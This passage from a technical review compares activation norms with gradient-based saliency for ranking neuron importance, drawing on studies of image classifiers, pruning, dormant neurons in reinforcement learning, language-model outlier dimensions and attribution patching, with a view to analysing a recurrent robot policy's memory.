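*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tested how much robot policies rely on memory by replacing their whole LSTM state with its average from normal runs. It used the average instead of zeros because zeros might not resemble any state the policy normally reaches. The replacement affected ordinary agents slightly, but it significantly affected agents trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated scene. Some recurrent policies therefore barely need their memory, so a comparison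 of norms and gradients should start with a policy that needs it.

### Activation size and removal in image classifiers

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) made the most direct comparison in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, using a network that labels photographs. They removed filters one at a time and recorded how much the logit of the predicted label fell. They then correlated this drop with four scores, using the ten highest-scoring filters for each of 100 photographs.

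One score was activation, and another was gradient times activation. Internal influence averages a filter's gradient as the input changes from a blank image to the photograph, without multiplying it by the activation. Conductance divides the pixels' integrated gradients among the hidden units they pass through. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that a unit's total conductance equals path integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which makes conductance easier to calculate.

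The researchers also trained small classifiers on the filters that each score selected. The accuracies below are averages over four tasks with five labels each.

| Score | Correlation with removal | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
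| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Activation did worst on every measure in the table. But the correlations cover only filters that already scored highly, so they don't show how well activation separates important filters from unimportant ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn that removing one filter at a time artificially favours gradient times activation, because each removal is much like computing a gradient over a larger step. The classifier test doesn't have this bias, but it measures what information the filters carry, not whether the original network used it.

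Internal influence is the closest of the four to gradient saliency, and it was less useful for finding decisive filters than its correlation of 0.487 suggests. Removing the ten filters it ranked highest changed the predicted label for only 5 of the 100 photographs. With conductance, removing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the label.

### Pruning by activation and by gradient

Pruning removes parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs, so researchers need to predict which parts it can lose. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, removed each feature map of several image classifiers in turn and measured the absolute change in the training loss. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and several scores that take less computation, including the mean activation and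 the absolute value of the product of the activation and the training-loss gradient.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the correlation for mean activation, then the correlation for gradient times activation. Each row lists the network, VGG-16 or AlexNet, and the set of images.

| Network and images | Within each layer | Across layers, raw | Across layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.56, 0.73 | 0.35, 0.14 | 0.64, 0.73 |
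| VGG-16, flowers | 0.51, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.02 | 0.66, 0.70 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.57, 0.81 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.54, 0.78 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.65, 0.77 | 0.51, 0.37 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09, 0.58 | 0.00, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.55 |

Gradient times activation was better than activation within layers in all five cases. Across layers, its raw scores were often worse than activation, because their typical size depends on the layer. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer fixed this. The DRLViz agent has only one memory layer, so the within-layer results apply to it. A policy with several recurrent layers would need the rescaling.

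The advantage of gradient times activation also varied with depth. In VGG-16 on the bird images, the correlations in the first layer were 0.65 for activation and 0.95 for gradient times activation, but both were 0.77 in the last convolutional layer. The DRLViz memory feeds directly into the action layer, so it may resemble the last layer more than the first. However, the two measures tied in only one layer of one network, and in the neighbouring layer gradient times activation still had the higher correlation, 0.72 against 0.60.

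These correlations have the same bias towards gradient times activation as those of Dhamdhere and colleagues. Molchanov and colleagues also didn't include the gradient alone, so their results support combining the two scores more than replacing norms with gradient saliency.

They then pruned the networks, retraining briefly after each removal. On the bird images, gradient times activation preserved accuracy best at nearly every level of pruning. On ImageNet, it beat random removal by 1 to 10 percentage points when the same number of maps were removed, but by at most 4 points for the same reduction in computation. Retraining lets the remaining maps take over the functions of the removed ones, so accuracy after pruning is weaker evidence of what the original network used.

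When the network was not retrained, even the exact effect of removing each feature map alone was an imperfect guide to which maps to remove. Removing the maps with the smallest absolute effect on the loss preserved accuracy better than starting with those whose removal lowered the loss, because large individual changes added up and made the network unstable.

One of the pruned networks was a recurrent network that recognized 25 hand gestures in video. Pruning by gradient times activation cut its computation by a factor of 12.6, and after further training its accuracy was 78.2%, down from 80.7% before pruning. However, the pruning targeted the network's convolutional filters, and Molchanov and colleagues did not report a version pruned by activation alone.

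### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

A recent comparison of activations and gradients in reinforcement learning concerns a different question, which is whether a neuron can still learn. During training, some neurons stop adapting to new data. Sokar and colleagues had proposed finding them by a dormant-neuron score based on activations, and a method called ReDo resets the neurons it selects. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed a gradient counterpart called GraMa and a resetting method, ReGraMa, based on it:

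```
dormant score_i = average |h_i|     / layer mean of average |h|
GraMa score_i   = average |∂L/∂h_i| / layer mean of average |∂L/∂h|
```

The averages run over a batch of data, and L is the training loss. Each method resets neurons whose score is at or below a small threshold. It draws new incoming weights from the original distribution and sets the outgoing weights to zero. Dividing by the layer mean doesn't change the order within a layer, so the dormant score ranks a layer's neurons in the same order as the activation norm would on the same data.

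Liu and colleagues first examined BRO-net, an agent with residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output), on a task where a simulated dog has to walk. They sorted neurons by the size of their activations and gradients and charted the share of each type. ReDo missed neurons with low learning capacity and reset a significant number with high capacity. But "learning capacity" here means gradient size, so the shares measure disagreement between the two scores and can't independently show which one is right.

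They give three reasons why activations mislead in newer agents, and tested each on the walking task with a variant of soft actor-critic (SAC), a common training algorithm:

- Networks with several branches add the branches together before the final activation, which hides how much each neuron contributed. ReDo lost its ability to identify dormant neurons in a residual version of SAC.
- With activation functions other than ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, a small output no longer means that a neuron is off. With Leaky ReLU, ReDo reset many neurons early in training and performance was lower.
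- Normalisation layers rescale outputs across the whole layer, so a neuron's value partly depends on its neighbours. In SAC with layer normalisation, ReDo's judgments of which neurons were dormant were inconsistent.

Each of these tests used only three training runs per method. The second reason applies most clearly to a GRU, whose elements can carry information even when their value is zero. The first also applies, since you can't tell from the size of a GRU element whether it came from the old value or the candidate. Normalisation matters only if the policy has normalisation layers.

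Returns give more independent evidence. ReGraMa earned more reward than ReDo and the unmodified BRO-net on four walking and standing tasks, with four runs each. When the researchers doubled the network's size, ReDo lowered performance while ReGraMa still improved it. ReGraMa also did better with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. In SAC with tanh or sigmoid activations, ReDo sometimes did worse than no resetting. ReGraMa improved on ReDo with tanh, but the share of inactive neurons still rose during training.

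In another test, the researchers pruned BRO-net using each score to identify inactive neurons. Pruning by GraMa reduced performance only minimally, and less than pruning by activation did. This agrees with Molchanov and colleagues' finding that gradients help to identify expendable units, and extends it to a gradient that is not multiplied by the activation. But the researchers pruned during training, so the remaining neurons could adapt.

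The two resetting methods worked about equally well on a simple fully connected ReLU network that learned new image categories over time. Liu and colleagues also prove that a neuron whose output is always zero has a GraMa score of zero. However, their proof uses the gradient that reaches the neuron's incoming weights, which is the gradient with respect to the output multiplied by the slope of the ReLU. The formula above and gradient saliency both use the gradient with respect to the output, which need not be zero. For example, if a neuron that always outputs zero has an outgoing weight of 3, a small increase in its output would still change the next layer. The similar results of the two resetting methods on simple networks therefore don't imply that activation norms and gradient saliency would agree there.

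GraMa's gradient is also that of the training loss, so it measures how strongly the current errors push a neuron to change, not how much the neuron influences an action. For the squared error that Liu and colleagues give for the agent's estimate Q of future reward,

`|∂L/∂h_i| = 2 * |Q - target| * |∂Q/∂h_i|`

The error factor is the same for every neuron on a given example, but it varies between examples. Suppose one neuron affects Q with a slope of 3 on an example where the error is 0.01, and another affects Q with a slope of 0.1 on an example where the error is 2. Their scores are 0.06 and 0.4, so the second neuron scores higher even though it has much less influence on Q.

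A neuron's correlation with actions isn't a reliable measure of its influence either. *How Do You Act?*, a 2020 study of a reinforcement-learning agent, disabled groups of 20 units in a layer of 400. Two of these ablations made the agent fail, and the correlation between the units' activity and the agent's actions generally rose. Less distinct correlations tended to go with higher returns.

### Large dimensions in language models

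Language models contain extreme examples of large activations that have little effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied cosine similarity, a common way to compare the vectors that a model assigns to two words. Cosine similarity multiplies the vectors' matching entries, adds the products and divides by the vectors' lengths, so a few large entries can dominate the result.

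In one layer of the model XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed 99.6% of the average similarity between random words. In the final layer, the top dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The researchers set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dominant dimensions had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

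A ranking by activation norm would also put XLNet's dominant dimension first. The XLNet case supports the earlier warning that elements can stay large without affecting a choice. It doesn't show that large dimensions are usually unimportant, since Timkey and van Schijndel note that removing dominant dimensions often changed predictions more than removing others did. They also cite concurrent work by Kovaleva and colleagues on outlier dimensions that disrupt language models.

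A GRU's memory stays between -1 and 1, so it can't produce a value of 180, and any mismatch in the DRLViz agent would have to be milder. An LSTM's cell state has no such limit. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation made similarities match human judgments better. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also varied widely. It might also be insufficient for a memory element that fluctuates widely but has small output weights.

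### Scoring attribution against interventions

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well different methods find the parts of a language model that perform a task. Each method ranks the connections between the model's components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of connections, then larger shares up to 100%, and patches the rest with values from a paired input. At each size, it calculates how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains. The final score is the area between the curve of these values and a perfect result, so lower is better.

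Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch as the gradient times the difference between the original and patched activations, which is gradient times activation with the patched value as the baseline. The information flow routes method ranks a connection by how similar the sending component's output is to the receiving component's input. It needs no gradient and is the closest method in the benchmark to a ranking by activations, although it doesn't measure activation size alone.

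| Ranking | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, names | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

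In the names task, the model must work out who received an object. The science questions come from the harder part of a school-level test. Attribution patching beat information flow routes in all 11 combinations of model and task that Mueller and colleagues tested, and information flow routes did worse than random in three of them. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers could use fewer examples, or because the effect of changing one connection doesn't predict the effect of changing many together.

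Attribution patching did worse when it used average activations as the baseline, scoring 0.29 instead of 0.03 for GPT-2 on the names task. The benchmark patches in values from paired inputs, which favors methods that use the same values. A comparison of norms and gradients on a recurrent policy should therefore use several replacement values, because the choice of test could determine which method does better.

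Gradient estimates can still be far from the effect of an actual patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities in the rest of the network, after the patched component. The curvature of the component's own activation function barely correlated with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), and correcting for it made the estimates worse. Their remedy adds the curvature of the output along the direction of the change:

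`estimate = gradient * change + 1/2 * curvature * change^2`

The reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A value near 0 suggests that the gradient estimate is sound, while a value near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

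The earlier four-element agent shows what this adds. The table gives the change in the probability of going forward when element 2 becomes zero.

| State | Reliability score | Gradient only | With curvature | Five corrected steps | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | -0.252 | -0.402 | -0.384 | -0.382 |
| B | 1.49 | -0.007 | -0.018 | -0.043 | -0.045 |

In state B, where the policy is nearly certain, one correction still misses most of the effect, but five steps recover almost all of it. The logit margin of a linear readout has zero curvature, so it needs no correction. The check would be more useful for policies with deep readouts, or for effects that pass through many GRU updates.

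| Study | Network | What it ranked | Yardstick | Result | What it leaves unknown about recurrent policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamdhere and colleagues | Image classifier | Filters | Drop in a logit after removal | Correlation of 0.07 for activation, 0.487 for path-averaged gradient, 0.92 for gradient times activation | Whether the order holds for signed memory values and choices between actions |
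| Molchanov and colleagues | Image classifiers | Feature maps | Change in training loss after removal | Gradient times activation beat mean activation within layers in all five cases | How gradient saliency alone would do, and whether effects on later steps change the ranking |
| Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning agents without recurrent memory | Neurons to reset | Return after resetting or pruning | Loss gradients beat activations in complex networks and matched them in a simple one | Which elements influence the actions of a finished policy |
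| Timkey and van Schijndel | Language models | Dimensions of word vectors | Change in predicted words after zeroing | Some dominant dimensions had almost no effect | How often this happens when values can't exceed 1, and whether gradients would do better |
| Mueller and colleagues | Language models | Connections between components | Behaviour that remains after patching the rest | Attribution patching beat a similarity-based ranking in all 11 cases | How activation norms would score, and what happens when actions change later observations |
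| Zhang and Wang | Language models | Internal components | Exact patching | Curvature corrections reduced errors in gradient estimates | How large the errors become over hundreds of memory updates |
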